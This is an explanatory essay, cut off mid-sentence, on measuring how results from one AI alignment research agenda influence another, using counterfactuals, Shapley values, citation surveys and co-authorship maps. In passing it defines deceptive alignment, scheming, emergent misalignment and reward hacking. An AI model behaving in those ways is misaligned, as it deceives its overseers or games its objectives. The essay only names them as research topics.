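# Estimating how much one alignment agenda's results changed another's

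## What a transfer between agendas is, and what its size means

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want, and keep doing it as the systems become more capable. Researchers have split this work into agendas, which are lines of research held together by shared methods, aims or people, usually across several papers and often across several organisations. A cross-agenda transfer occurs when a result, method, idea or person from a source agenda changes the work of a receiving agenda. For example, a team might use a tool from another agenda in its experiments, or drop a plan because of a failure in that agenda's work.

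People who fund or manage alignment research have a practical interest in the size of these transfers. If part of the case for funding agenda A is that it helps agenda B, someone should be able to estimate how much. This is hard because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without A's results.

### Agendas and their borders

The definition above follows the 2025 Shallow Review, a yearly survey of technical AI safety by Arb Research. The survey's *Methodology* page treats an agenda as an abstraction that spans papers and organisations "in a messy many-to-many relation". Three of its roughly 70 agendas, in a line each:

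- Reverse engineering: take a trained model apart into interacting components, describe what each one computes, and test the description by checking the components' causal effects.
- Iterative alignment: nudge a model towards wanted behaviour by optimising its outputs, as the post-training teams at most AI companies do.
- Chain-of-thought monitoring: read the reasoning that a model produces in ordinary language, and look there for signs of deception or other misbehaviour.

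These three differ in kind. *Methodology* contrasts Anthropic's work on circuits (the components in the first example), which is very coherent, with iterative alignment, which is enormous and has no leader. Arb Research puts iterative alignment's staff at more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense". A team can decide to change course, but it is much less clear what it would mean for iterative alignment to do so. A transfer into an agenda like that is a transfer into some of its teams.

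The borders between agendas are also a choice. The survey's compilers let the same paper or person appear under several agendas. They split and merged agendas as they went, and they describe the taxonomy as specific to its year. They divided the field at the top level into "control" and "understanding" in 2024, then into "black-box" and "white-box" work in 2025. They also tried automated clustering but were unimpressed by the results.

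This matters for measurement because moving a border between agendas can change the number of transfers counted. Arb Research lists reverse engineering separately from activation engineering, which modifies a model's internal activations to steer its outputs. If an estimator merges the two under "interpretability", the study of what goes on inside models, exchanges between them no longer count as transfers, and the total falls even though the research hasn't changed. A paper that belongs to both agendas is also ambiguous, since it could be evidence of a transfer or simply a paper on the border. It is sensible to fix the borders before counting and then check whether the answer holds with different borders.

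### What can transfer

Technique reuse is a transfer in which the receiving agenda applies a method that the source agenda built. For example, interpretability researchers train probes, small classifiers that detect some property from a model's internal activations, and a group that wants to catch deception in deployed systems can use them. Technique reuse is the easiest kind of transfer to trace because it tends to leave citations and shared code.

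A finding is a claim about how models or methods behave. One example from Arb Research's survey is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave much more broadly. The survey treats the follow-up work as a new agenda. A finding can also be negative, as when a method fails to do what its users hoped and other teams learn not to spend a year on it.

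Questions and aims also travel. In the survey's entry for reverse engineering, one reason to want a model's circuit diagram is that it would allow high-confidence alignment auditing, meaning the inspection of a model for hidden flaws or goals. That is an auditor's aim inside an interpretability agenda. (The entry does not establish who had the idea first, which is a standing problem with this kind of transfer.)

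Finally, people carry skills, hunches and contacts that no paper contains. They can carry these between agendas without changing jobs. For example, Arb Research lists Mikita Balesni and Rohin Shah under both chain-of-thought monitoring and the evaluation of models for scheming, the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal.

The type of result transferred does not determine its effect on the receiving agenda. A technique may be used in an existing project, or it may make a whole set of questions look answerable for the first time. The second effect is a change of direction, in which researchers on the receiving agenda take up or drop questions because of the transfer, whether or not they adopt any method. Negative findings affect other agendas almost entirely by changing their direction.

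### Counterfactual size

Let Y be some outcome of the receiving agenda over a stated period. The counterfactual size of a transfer is

size = Y(with) − Y(without),

where Y(with) is the outcome that occurred and Y(without) is the outcome that would have occurred had the source agenda's contribution never arrived. The size can be negative, since a fashionable method may lead a receiving agenda astray.

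We can observe only Y(with). The other term has to be estimated, and the standard mistake is to remove one actor while holding everybody else's behaviour fixed. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a post on a forum about comparing charities' impact, warns against this using the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, which spends $1 million on bednets. If it had spent nothing, Britain's aid ministry would have spent $500,000 on them. The foundation's impact is therefore its $1 million, minus the ministry's $500,000, plus the value of whatever the ministry bought instead. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, assumes that the ministry's alternative was half as valuable as bednets, which makes the foundation's impact equivalent to $750,000 spent on bednets.

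Research teams adjust in the same way. Without the source agenda's tool, the receiving team builds a rougher one, borrows from somebody else, or works on another problem for a while. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, another forum post, applies the point to science in general, saying that a discovery probably had little counterfactual impact if someone else would have made it shortly afterwards.

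Some evidence suggests that substitutes are common. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) selected 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an older one, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without citing its references. They treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries, and concluded that breakthroughs generally come in multiples. For example, they paired Alonzo Church (1936) with Alan Turing (1937), who separately reformulated Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

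This is only suggestive evidence for estimating a transfer. Li and colleagues argue that a displacing paper addresses the same problem as its predecessor partly because the two share a field label in 62% of cases, against 1.5% expected by chance. But there are only 292 labels, and two papers are not interchangeable just because both are in molecular biology. The data also exclude conference papers, which make up much of the machine learning literature. Most importantly, Y(without) depends on how long a particular substitute would have taken to arrive, and a count of multiples does not measure that delay.

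### Four units that do not add up

The formula leaves Y open. Four choices are natural.

| Unit | What Y records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Months of acceleration | The date on which the receiving agenda reaches a given result | Results that the agenda would never have sought |
| Performance gained on a task | A score on a fixed test, such as the share of planted flaws that auditors find | Any decision to stop caring about that test |
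| Share of papers altered | The fraction of the agenda's papers that would have had different content | How much each one changed, and papers that nobody wrote |
| Researcher-years redirected | Working time that went to one question instead of another | Whether the new question was the better one |

(With dates the subtraction runs backwards, since an earlier date is the gain.)

One problem with combining all four quantities into a total is that they have different dimensions, so three months can't be added to four percentage points. An estimator could set conversion rates, but the total would then depend mostly on those rates, which are judgements about what research is worth.

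The less obvious problem is double counting. Suppose a borrowed method lets a team of four finish a project three months early. An estimator could record this as three months of acceleration, as one researcher-year of saved labour (four people times three months), as one researcher-year redirected if the team spends the saved time on a new problem, and as one altered paper. All four entries describe the same event, so their sum would depend mainly on how many categories the estimator used.

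Which of two transfers was larger can also depend on the unit. A new probe may raise a detection score by ten points without changing anyone's plans, while a discouraging result may raise no score but lead researchers to abandon a programme. The first transfer is larger when measured by performance, and the second is larger when measured in researcher-years. An estimate should therefore state its unit and the reason for choosing it.

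### Why the credits need not sum to the total

Even when measured in the same unit, the counterfactual sizes of several transfers do not generally add up to their joint effect. For example, if an auditing result worth 100 needs both a method from agenda A and a finding from agenda B, and either one alone yields nothing, then each transfer has a counterfactual size of 100, but their joint effect is also 100.

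Without A, the value falls from 100 to 0, so A's counterfactual value is 100. By the same reasoning, B's is also 100. The two credits sum to 200, although the result is worth only 100.

The Shapley share, an idea from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this. List every order in which the contributors could have joined, note what each one adds at the moment of joining, and average over the orders. For n contributors, with v(S) the value that a set S of them would produce alone,

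share of i = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S together with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders and S is whoever comes before i in each. With two contributors there are two orders. If A comes first, A adds 0 and B adds 100. If B comes first, the figures swap. Each averages 50, and the shares sum to 100. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, make the same calculation for two farmers shifting a lump of hardened magma that neither can lift alone. Judged by the order in which they turned up, the first farmer contributed nothing and the second moved the whole lump, which is silly.

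If the contributions are instead interchangeable, A alone, B alone or both together give 100. Without A, B still delivers the full 100, so A's counterfactual value is 0, and by the same reasoning so is B's. The counterfactual credits then sum to 0, even though the result is worth 100. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. The Shapley share is again 50 each, because whoever comes first adds 100 and whoever comes second adds 0, averaged over both orders.

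| Case | Counterfactual value of each | Sum | Shapley share of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both necessary | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Interchangeable | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Sempere concludes that people should generally prefer Shapley shares, partly because of incentives. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each and can either jointly fund a project worth 15 or each fund a separate project worth 10. If each maximises counterfactual value, both choose the joint project because each can then claim the full 15, and the total value is 15 instead of 20.

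*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues the opposite, that the individual counterfactuals are correct and the mistake is adding them. What would have happened without A is a different question from what would have happened without both A and B, so there is no reason to expect the separate impacts of A and B to add up to their joint impact. In the discussion below the post, a defender of this view describes a $2 action that tips a project into producing $1 billion of benefit. Someone who claims only a billionth of the credit values the action at $1 and declines to take it. Another participant replies that a proper Shapley calculation would also subtract everyone's opportunity costs, which might resolve the problem.

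The counterfactual is the right measure of a transfer's size. In the second table, the Shapley share is 50 both when agenda B could not have succeeded without agenda A and when it would have done almost as well without it, but an estimate of influence has to distinguish these cases. Shapley shares are useful for dividing credit for one result among several source agendas, because the shares don't add up to more than the total credit.

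Shapley shares are also harder to compute, because they need a value for every combination of contributors, while a counterfactual needs only one imagined history. Three contributors have eight combinations and ten have 1,024, of which only one ever happened. Côté and Steuwer, who think the Shapley value is the correct tool in principle, say that evaluators of aid never have that much information. Historians of alignment research are unlikely to have it either.

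Shapley shares also depend on where the estimator draws the borders between agendas. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates 3 million people and a charity whose reminders bring in another 500,000. The charity's Shapley share is 250,000 people if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. Splitting an interpretability agenda into ten would likewise change its partners' shares.

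### An invented example

The following two transfers are invented, and so are all their numbers.

Researchers in a source agenda publish a technique. Over the next 20 months, 40 papers in the receiving agenda reuse and cite it. Most of the researchers who reuse it don't know that a second group would have released an equally good method one month after the first was published.

A paper from the same source agenda reports that a popular approach does not work on realistic models. Three papers cite this negative result. But a team of five in the receiving agenda reads it and turns to something else. They would otherwise have spent the two years they had planned on that approach, so the result redirects ten researcher-years.

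The technique has more citations than the negative result, 40 to 3, but its counterfactual size is smaller. Suppose that each of the 40 papers has two authors and that two papers start each month. Without the technique, the two papers due to start in the first month would have waited a month for the substitute, so four researchers would have lost a month each, or a third of a researcher-year in total. The negative result's counterfactual size is ten researcher-years. Even if all 40 papers had slipped by a month, which is an absurdly generous assumption, the loss would have been 80 researcher-months, or under seven researcher-years.

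The comparison is a little rough, because a year lost to delay is not the same as a year redirected, and the ten years don't measure whether the team's new project was any good. The ranking also depends on the assumption that the team would have persisted. If the team would have discovered the problem on its own after six months, the negative result redirected only two and a half researcher-years. That figure would fall below the technique's third of a year only if the team would have discovered the problem within about three and a half weeks.

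The assumption about the technique matters just as much. Suppose no substitute had been coming and each paper took its two authors six months. Then 40 researcher-years of work would have had to go elsewhere, and the technique would score higher on both measures. The citation counts would still be 40 and 3, because a citation records that an author used or mentioned a paper, not what the author would otherwise have done. Citations also miss the negative result's effect on the team of five, because the papers they would have written on the abandoned approach don't exist and so can't cite it.

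## Citations checked against what authors say influenced them

When researchers ask authors how much each cited work influenced them, the authors report a substantial influence for only a minority of citations. A raw count of citations between two agendas therefore overstates how often one changed the other's work. Counts also miss some influence, because authors use ideas without citing where they came from.

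### Asking the citing authors

The broadest of these surveys is in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022). In early 2018 they emailed 63,049 corresponding authors of papers from 2015 and asked each about two references in their own paper. The 9,380 who finished the survey (about 15%) answered questions on 17,154 citations in 15 fields. Computer science was not included, and the nearest fields were electrical engineering and telecommunications.

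The central question was "How much did this reference influence the research choices in your paper?" Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, an earlier version of the same work, describe the five possible answers:

1. Very minor: the paper would have been very similar without the reference.
2. Minor: the reference influenced a small part, such as a sentence or two of discussion.
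3. Moderate: it influenced an important part, such as an additional analysis.
4. Major: it influenced a core part, such as the choice of theory or method.
5. Very major: it motivated the entire project.

Authors put 53.6% of the citations in the bottom two categories and 17.6% in the top two. These figures leave out self-citations, because researchers tend to rate their own papers generously.

The 17.6% combines the top two categories, but separate figures would be more useful for estimating cross-agenda transfer. Choosing a method because of a reference is close to technique reuse, while starting a project because of one is a change of direction. The examples in the answer options are also all things that a reference added to a paper, so it isn't clear what an author should tick if a reference led them not to run an experiment. The 2020 version is more informative about timing. Authors had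 found about 58% of their references before the project began or in its early stages, and they found the other 42% or so too late for those references to have much effect on the choice of question.

Teplitskiy and colleagues found that authors were more likely to have been substantially influenced by the highly cited papers they referenced than by the obscure ones, although one might expect famous papers to be cited more out of habit. Comparing references cited by the same author, they estimated that a reference with one citation had a 6.2% chance of having had a major or very major influence. The chance was 15.6% for a reference with 1,000 citations and 20.6% for one with 10,000. In many fields, it changed little below about 100 citations, the range that includes most papers.

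This pattern might arise because better papers attract both more citations and closer reading. A high citation count might also make people read a paper more carefully. To test part of that second explanation, the researchers ran an experiment inside the survey. They showed a random 15% of respondents the reference's citation count and its rank within its field, then asked all respondents to rate its quality. Seeing this information lowered the ratings of papers in the bottom half of the citation ranking, by about three percentile points for overall quality, and made no substantial difference in the top half.

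A low citation count makes readers think less of a paper. The experiment does not show that the count changes how much the paper influences them, since their answers to the influence question did not measurably change. They had already read, or at least cited, the papers before the experiment. The evidence that a good opinion of a paper leads to close reading, and that close reading leads to influence, is correlational.

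Teplitskiy and colleagues take the unchanged influence answers as a sign that respondents were not simply flattering prestigious papers. That seems fair, but it addresses only one source of error. Respondents also had to remember why they made certain choices in a paper about three years old. And the researchers asked only about papers respondents had cited, so we can't tell how much influence respondents would have claimed for a similar paper they had not cited.

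### A placebo for citations

Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000), in *The Meaning of Patent Citations*, had already built that comparison into a survey of inventors. Patents cite the earlier patents that they build on, and economists use these citations to trace how knowledge spreads. The researchers asked inventors of US patents from 1993 about three earlier patents. The inventor's own patent cited two of them. The third was a placebo, from the same technology class and year as one of the cited patents, which the inventor's patent did not cite. The questionnaire described all three as cited. (Several inventors wrote back to say that the placebo was a mistake.)

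The 166 inventors who responded said how familiar they were with each earlier invention, when and how they had learned of it, and what they had got from it. Jaffe and colleagues turned the four answers into a score from 0 to 8. Cited patents averaged 2.21 and placebos 0.53, so a citation is evidence, though limited, that knowledge passed from one inventor to another. About half of the citations matched no communication the inventors could perceive, and their scores were similar to the placebos'. For a little under a third of the cited patents, the inventor had not known of the work before the survey.

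Much of this noise is specific to patents, because lawyers and examiners add citations that the inventor never sees. Researchers choose most of the references in their own papers. The two surveys' similar results, both near one half, shouldn't count as confirmation because one survey was about communication and the other was about research choices.

The survey's design applies to alignment research better than its results do. The placebo is a similar patent that the inventor's patent did not cite, and its score of 0.53 estimates how much contact inventors report with work in their area regardless of citation. An alignment version would ask auditing researchers about two interpretability papers they cited and one similar paper they did not. If they credited the uncited paper with nearly as much influence, their answers about the cited papers would be weak evidence that those papers had affected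 their work.

Jaffe and colleagues also surveyed 214 inventors of the cited patents, expecting them to exaggerate their influence as much as the citing inventors played it down. On five-point scales, the cited inventors rated the citing inventors' likely awareness of their work at 3.2 on average, while the citing inventors rated their own familiarity with it at 2.5. Both inventors replied in only about 60 pairs, and their answers typically correlated at about 0.25, which is weak agreement about whether a particular transfer took place.

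### Why a noisy count can still be useful

Despite all this, Jaffe and colleagues recommend patent citations for aggregate work, such as comparing flows of knowledge between regions or between types of organisation. The reason is statistical. Suppose that each citation has a probability p of marking a major influence, independently of the others. Among N citations,

expected number of major influences = pN,

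standard deviation = √(Np(1 − p)).

At p = 0.176, the rate from Teplitskiy and colleagues, the expected number for 10 citations is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 1.2. The typical error is about two thirds of the estimate, so the count provides very little information. For 200 citations, the expected number is 35 and the standard deviation is 5.4, which reduces the typical error to about 15%.

If p is also the same for every pair of agendas, it cancels out of comparisons, so twice as many citations means about twice as many influences. Anyone who compares citation flows between alignment agendas relies on an assumption like this.

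The weak point is the assumption that p, the chance that a citation reflects a major influence, is the same for both source agendas. In the survey of authors, p varied with how well known the cited papers were, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that difference. If one agenda has 300 citations, all to obscure papers at the 6.2% rate, and another has 100, all to very famous papers at the 20.6% rate, the expected numbers of major influences are about 19 and 21, so the second agenda comes out slightly ahead with a third of the citations.

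### Predicting which references mattered

An estimator can look at how the citing paper uses each reference instead of applying one rate to every citation. For *Measuring academic influence* (2015), Zhu, Turney and colleagues recruited 40 researchers, 30 of them computer scientists, through a blog post. The volunteers listed the essential references in 100 of their own papers, meaning references that had inspired or strongly influenced the algorithm, the experimental design or the choice of research problem. They marked 322 of the 3,143 references (10.3%) as influential, or about three per paper.

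That rate is weak evidence because the researchers' form probably influenced the volunteers' answers. It told them that most papers rest on one to four essential references, and they averaged 3.2.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the volunteers' choices from the text. They scored it by the F-measure, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the classifier's picks that the volunteers had marked, and R is the share of the volunteers' marked references that the classifier picked.

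| Information given to the classifier | F-measure |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0.10 |
| How often the wider literature cites the reference | 0.12 |
| How often the paper mentions the reference in its text | 0.35 |
| The same, plus similarity between the reference's title and the paper's core sections | 0.39 |
| The same, plus the number of sections that mention the reference | 0.41 |
| The same, plus whether it is a self-citation | 0.42 |

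Most of the predictive power came from the number of times a paper mentions a reference, which anyone with the full text can count. Positive or emotional words near a citation were almost useless. Even the best model had a precision of only 0.43, so more than half of the references it picked were ones the volunteers had not marked as influential. That is good enough to improve a ranking of several hundred citations, but not to decide whether one particular transfer mattered.

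Counting mentions probably also gives more weight to papers whose techniques were reused. A team that borrows a probe will name it in the method, the experiments, and perhaps the limitations. A paper that persuaded the team to work on deception may appear only once, in the opening paragraph. The volunteers could mark both kinds of reference as influential, but they only answered yes or no, so their labels can't show whether the classifier misses one kind more often.

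### Ideas that authors use without citing

All of these corrections start from citations that exist. A hidden citation is a clear mention of a discovery in a paper's text without a reference to the work that introduced it. Few physicists who write about general relativity cite Einstein's 1915 paper, for example. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, devised a way to find such mentions automatically. For physics, it works as follows:

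1. Take the 9,999 most cited papers in the collection. Wherever another paper cites one of them, record up to three phrases that come just before the citation. This yields about 3.6 million pairs of a phrase and a cited paper.
2. Run a topic model, an algorithm that groups phrases and papers that tend to occur together, and let it assign every pair to one of 2,000 topics.
3. Call a phrase a catchphrase if at least 95% of its occurrences belong to one topic. "Quantum discord" qualifies easily, with 1,916 of its 1,919 occurrences in the same topic.
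4. Call a paper foundational for a topic if it accounts for at least 5% of the topic's pairs. The main quantum discord paper accounts for 2,091 of 9,742, or about 21%. Leave out books and reviews.
5. Search the full text of 708,484 physics papers for the catchphrases. A paper that contains a catchphrase but cites none of the topic's foundational papers counts as one hidden citation.

The strict threshold for catchphrases excludes general terms such as "quantum mechanics", which don't refer to a particular paper. As a check, two specialists each named the most fundamental paper for ten topics, and the algorithm found 18 of the 20.

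Across the foundational papers, Meng and colleagues found an average of 0.98 hidden citations for each explicit one. The highest ratio they mention is 8.8, for the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation. They call such figures for single papers provisional, because the method counts hidden citations by topic and then divides them among the topic's foundational papers. The more often authors mentioned a topic, the less likely they were to cite its source.

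An estimator can recover some of the missing credit by following citations for two steps. In most of the topics the researchers examined closely, around 60% of hidden citations came with a reference to another paper that did cite the foundational one. Following citations this far would also pick up a great many papers unrelated to the transfer.

A mention is also no better than a citation as proof of influence. Meng and colleagues did not ask authors whether the ideas they mentioned had affected their choices, so their data can't be used to estimate what share of hidden citations would count as major.

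Many alignment terms could attract hidden citations. "Deceptive alignment", the idea that a model might behave well in training in order to pursue a different goal later, is a good candidate because the phrase is distinctive and researchers can use it without explanation. "Emergent misalignment" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback" are also candidates, though several papers might share the credit for the latter. "Reward hacking", where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, may be too general to trace to one source. The method would miss "scheming" because it discards single words. These are guesses. The preprints that Meng and colleagues analysed end in January 2019, so their results can't show whether terms that spread later attract hidden citations.

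Hidden citations would be at best an incomplete record of changes of direction. A concept can reshape a team's questions and survive only as vocabulary, but techniques become vocabulary too, and one of the paper's main examples is a numerical method in condensed matter physics. A team that quietly drops a project also leaves no phrase to search for.

### Correcting a count of 200

Suppose papers in a receiving agenda cite papers from a source agenda 200 times over two years. This count is invented, and the rates below come from other fields, except for Zhu and colleagues' small, mostly computer-science sample. The arithmetic shows how far a correction could move the count but does not estimate any real transfer.

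| Assumption | Citations, including hidden ones | Major influences |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate in the survey of authors (17.6%) | 200 | 35 |
| Every cited paper is obscure (6.2%) | 200 | 12 |
| Every cited paper is very famous (20.6%) | 200 | 41 |
| Rate among the volunteers of Zhu and colleagues (10.3%) | 200 | 21 |
| Average rate, plus 0.98 hidden citations for each explicit one | 396 | 70 |

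The estimate in the last row is high because its ratio of 0.98 comes from foundational papers, which had 434 explicit citations on average, against 1.4 for all the physics papers in the collection. If only 50 of the 200 citations go to papers of that kind, they add 49 hidden citations, and the estimate is 44 major influences. If instead 20 of the 200 go to a single paper with the inflation paper's ratio, that paper adds 176 hidden citations, and the estimate is 66. Both figures assume that hidden citations mark major influence as often as explicit ones do.

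The 17.6% is itself a self-report, and authors can be wrong in two ways. Zhu and colleagues point out that they may credit a paper because it is popular or respected, and that they may overlook a real influence or be too jealous to admit it. Let r be the share of citations that authors report as major and t the true share. Let s be the chance that they report a major influence when there was one, and f the chance that they report one when there wasn't. Then

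r = st + f(1 − t), so t = (r − f)/(s − f).

Nobody knows s and f for these surveys, so the following values are invented too. If authors recognise 80% of major influences and wrongly claim 10% of the rest, then t = (0.176 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or about 11%, and the 200 citations contain 22 major influences. If they recognise only half and wrongly claim 2%, t is about 33% and the citations contain 65 major influences. False claims matter a lot here because most references had no major influence, so authors have many chances to make them.

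A reasonable central figure is 35, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. It counts influences but doesn't measure how different the work would have been without them.

The correction is misleading for small counts. In the earlier invented example, applying the average rate to the three citations of the negative result gives an estimate of about half a major influence. Emailing the three sets of authors would make more sense.

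## Maps of the alignment field built from papers and authors

Researchers have mapped AI safety several times by linking authors who write together, papers that cite each other, or texts that use similar words. These maps mostly measure how close two groups of people or papers are. Closeness probably makes a transfer more likely, but it doesn't show that one happened or in which direction. A table of how often each alignment agenda cites each of the others would come nearer to showing both. Nobody appears to have published one as of October 2026, although much of the data is public.

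### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to test how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, which concentrates on fairness, accountability and present harms. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept any that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. On a hand-labelled test set, this filter had false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The model's decisions agreed closely with two human annotators' on a sample of 120.

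The researchers labeled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from the corresponding list, and mixed otherwise. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers together. They then dropped authors with only one paper and linked any two of the remaining 4,564 who had written a paper together.

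Homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group, was 83.1% among authors and 71.2% in a second network, which links papers that share an author. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to a few bridge authors. Someone who writes one paper with safety researchers and another with ethics researchers links those two papers directly, even if the two sets of co-authors never meet.

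The 83.1% homophily figure for authors seems to cover only the 2,236 whose papers matched just one list. It would then omit the 2,328 mixed authors (51% of the 4,564), who published on both sides and are the most likely to have carried results between them. Roytburg and Miller also report homophily of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, and the three figures are consistent if links to mixed authors don't count. For each link between a safety author and an ethics author, there are then 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics, so the overall share of links within groups is 4.91/5.91, or 83.1%. The same calculation reproduces the 71.2% for papers.

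The separation among those 2,236 authors is real. If the two labels were assigned at random, about 51% of the links would join authors with the same label. Roytburg and Miller tested their result against two null models, which are randomised versions of the network. The first shuffles the labels but keeps the links, and the second randomises the links but keeps the number each author has. The observed homophily was far outside the range of both.

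Their result about bridges is weaker. The abstract attributes more than 85% of bridging connections to 5% of papers, and the conference version, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026), repeats the claim. But the underlying figures are for authors, not papers. They measure the share of shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers that pass through the 5% of authors with the most co-authors.

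| Most connected authors removed | Observed network | Shuffled labels | Randomised links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Shuffling the labels lowers the share only from 88.1% to 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration would therefore exist even if the "safety" and "ethics" labels meant nothing, because a few prolific people hold most co-authorship networks together. In the table, removing 200 authors cut the share by 37 points in the observed network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with randomised links. These figures don't support Roytburg and Miller's claim that the connection between the fields is extremely fragile and decays much faster than in the null models.

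The separation between safety and ethics researchers is also less stark when measured by co-authorship distance. Five or fewer co-authorship steps connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers.

Roytburg and Miller say that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas might still cross between the fields. (*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) mistakenly calls their result "citation homophily". They used co-authorship, partly because citations are noisy.) Their groups are also too broad to show transfers between alignment agendas. Their safety keywords include "mechanistic interpretability", "human feedback" and "AI auditing for safety", so if interpretability researchers help auditors find a hidden goal in a model, the map records only a link within safety.

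Another limit is that Roytburg and Miller exclude preprints. Their reasons are sensible, since preprints have not gone through peer review, many later appear at conferences and would count twice, and it is hard to say where a search for them should stop. But alignment researchers publish much of their work only as preprints, forum posts or company reports, so a conference corpus probably misses some of the agendas that matter most here.

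Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, included preprints and examined the papers' content instead of their authorship. They collected 3,555 papers on safety and ethics and had a language model score almost all of them from 1 to 4 on how directly each engages with the other field and how far it combines the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged.

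That is closer to measuring transfer, but a paper that takes a technique from the other field "purely as methodology" scores only 2 for integration. An ethics researcher who used an interpretability tool to audit a hiring model could easily be classed as disengaged, even though a safety result changed their work.

### A network of 200 safety papers

In 2026 a group of doctoral students in social science posted a co-authorship network of safety research alone. They chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, aiming to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, and checked their selection against four expert reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network.

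Fewer than 10% of authors had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter for betweenness, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had moved mid-career, for example between a university and a company, rather than from graduate school to a first job in industry.

Part of the association between changing affiliation and connecting other authors is built into the method. An author with only one paper in the corpus can't have different affiliations across papers. They also can't connect otherwise unlinked authors, because all their co-authors are already linked to each other. Authors with several papers could do both. A fair test would compare movers with non-movers who have the same number of papers, but it still wouldn't show whether the movers changed anyone's research.

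The students considered using citations but decided against it. They could not find a convincing way to weight citations by time in a field of fast-moving posts and preprints, and they thought a citation was more ambiguous than a shared byline. They were also studying how people collaborate, not who influences whom. That was a good reason to leave citations out, but it means their map can't be used to estimate influence.

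Readers objected that the corpus was too small and left out many papers from fellowship programmes, which pair early-career researchers with mentors from other institutions. One reader pointed out that MATS, the best known of these programmes, had contributed to about 185 papers, and guessed that adding the publication lists of several similar organisations would bring in 400 to 500 papers. The omission could also affect the students' finding that universities were at the centre of the network, because fellows may list a graduate programme as their affiliation even when a mentor from a company or nonprofit directs the work. The students agreed that a larger corpus would be an important check.

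### Two earlier maps

Two maps from 2022 grouped papers without using co-authorship. They are now mainly of historical interest, but each has a problem that a new map would have to avoid.

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated site for alignment research, and 707 papers from a preprint server. They used a language model to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lay close together, and a standard algorithm to divide the texts into five clusters, which they named agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment.

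They acknowledge that the choice of five was partly subjective, and that similar texts need not share a method or an agenda. Two papers may also use the same words because both responded to the same event, without either influencing the other.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of science from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in which an algorithm had grouped papers by their citations. They searched for clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained safety keywords and at least half were about AI. They found 42 and kept eight after reading titles and abstracts. The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers. Three were about robustness, two about interpretability and three about reward learning, where a system learns its objective as well as how to meet it.

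This map would be a poor basis for counting citations between agendas because it was itself built from citations. The algorithm groups papers that cite each other, so it tends to draw borders where citations are scarce, and a count across those borders will be low by construction. If two agendas began to cite each other heavily, the algorithm might merge them, and the count would miss the transfer between them just as it became large. The clusters are also unstable. A major update to the map in August 2021 broke up all eight before Toner and Acharya had published, although each had a fairly similar successor.

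### Building a table of citations between agendas

A better table would use agendas that somebody defined without looking at citations. The closest published precedent is at a much higher level: Digital Science, a research data company, counted how often papers in different AI-related fields of research cite one another. For alignment, the obvious starting point is the Shallow Review. Arb Research provides a spreadsheet of agendas and papers, together with its code and data. According to *Methodology*, the data include about 3,300 candidate links, of which around 800 made it into the review. An estimator could proceed as follows:

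1. Fix the list of agendas and copy each paper's labels from the spreadsheet.
2. Find each paper in a citation database, such as OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, and download its references.
3. Label the cited papers as well.
4. Count the citations from each agenda to each other agenda.
5. Compare each count with the number that agenda sizes alone would lead one to expect.

The third step is the most laborious. The 2025 review covers work from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025, and many of the papers cited in it will be older. The 2023 and 2024 reviews add about 200 and 300 links, but they use different taxonomies. The names of agendas also change. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a timeline of 323 events in the field, the last event for reward modelling is in 2017, but publications continue to 2025 under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Somebody would have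 to relabel the older papers by hand or check a language model's labels. Arb Research found that automated sorting systematically missed things and did a full manual pass.

For the last step, the expected number of citations from agenda i to agenda j is

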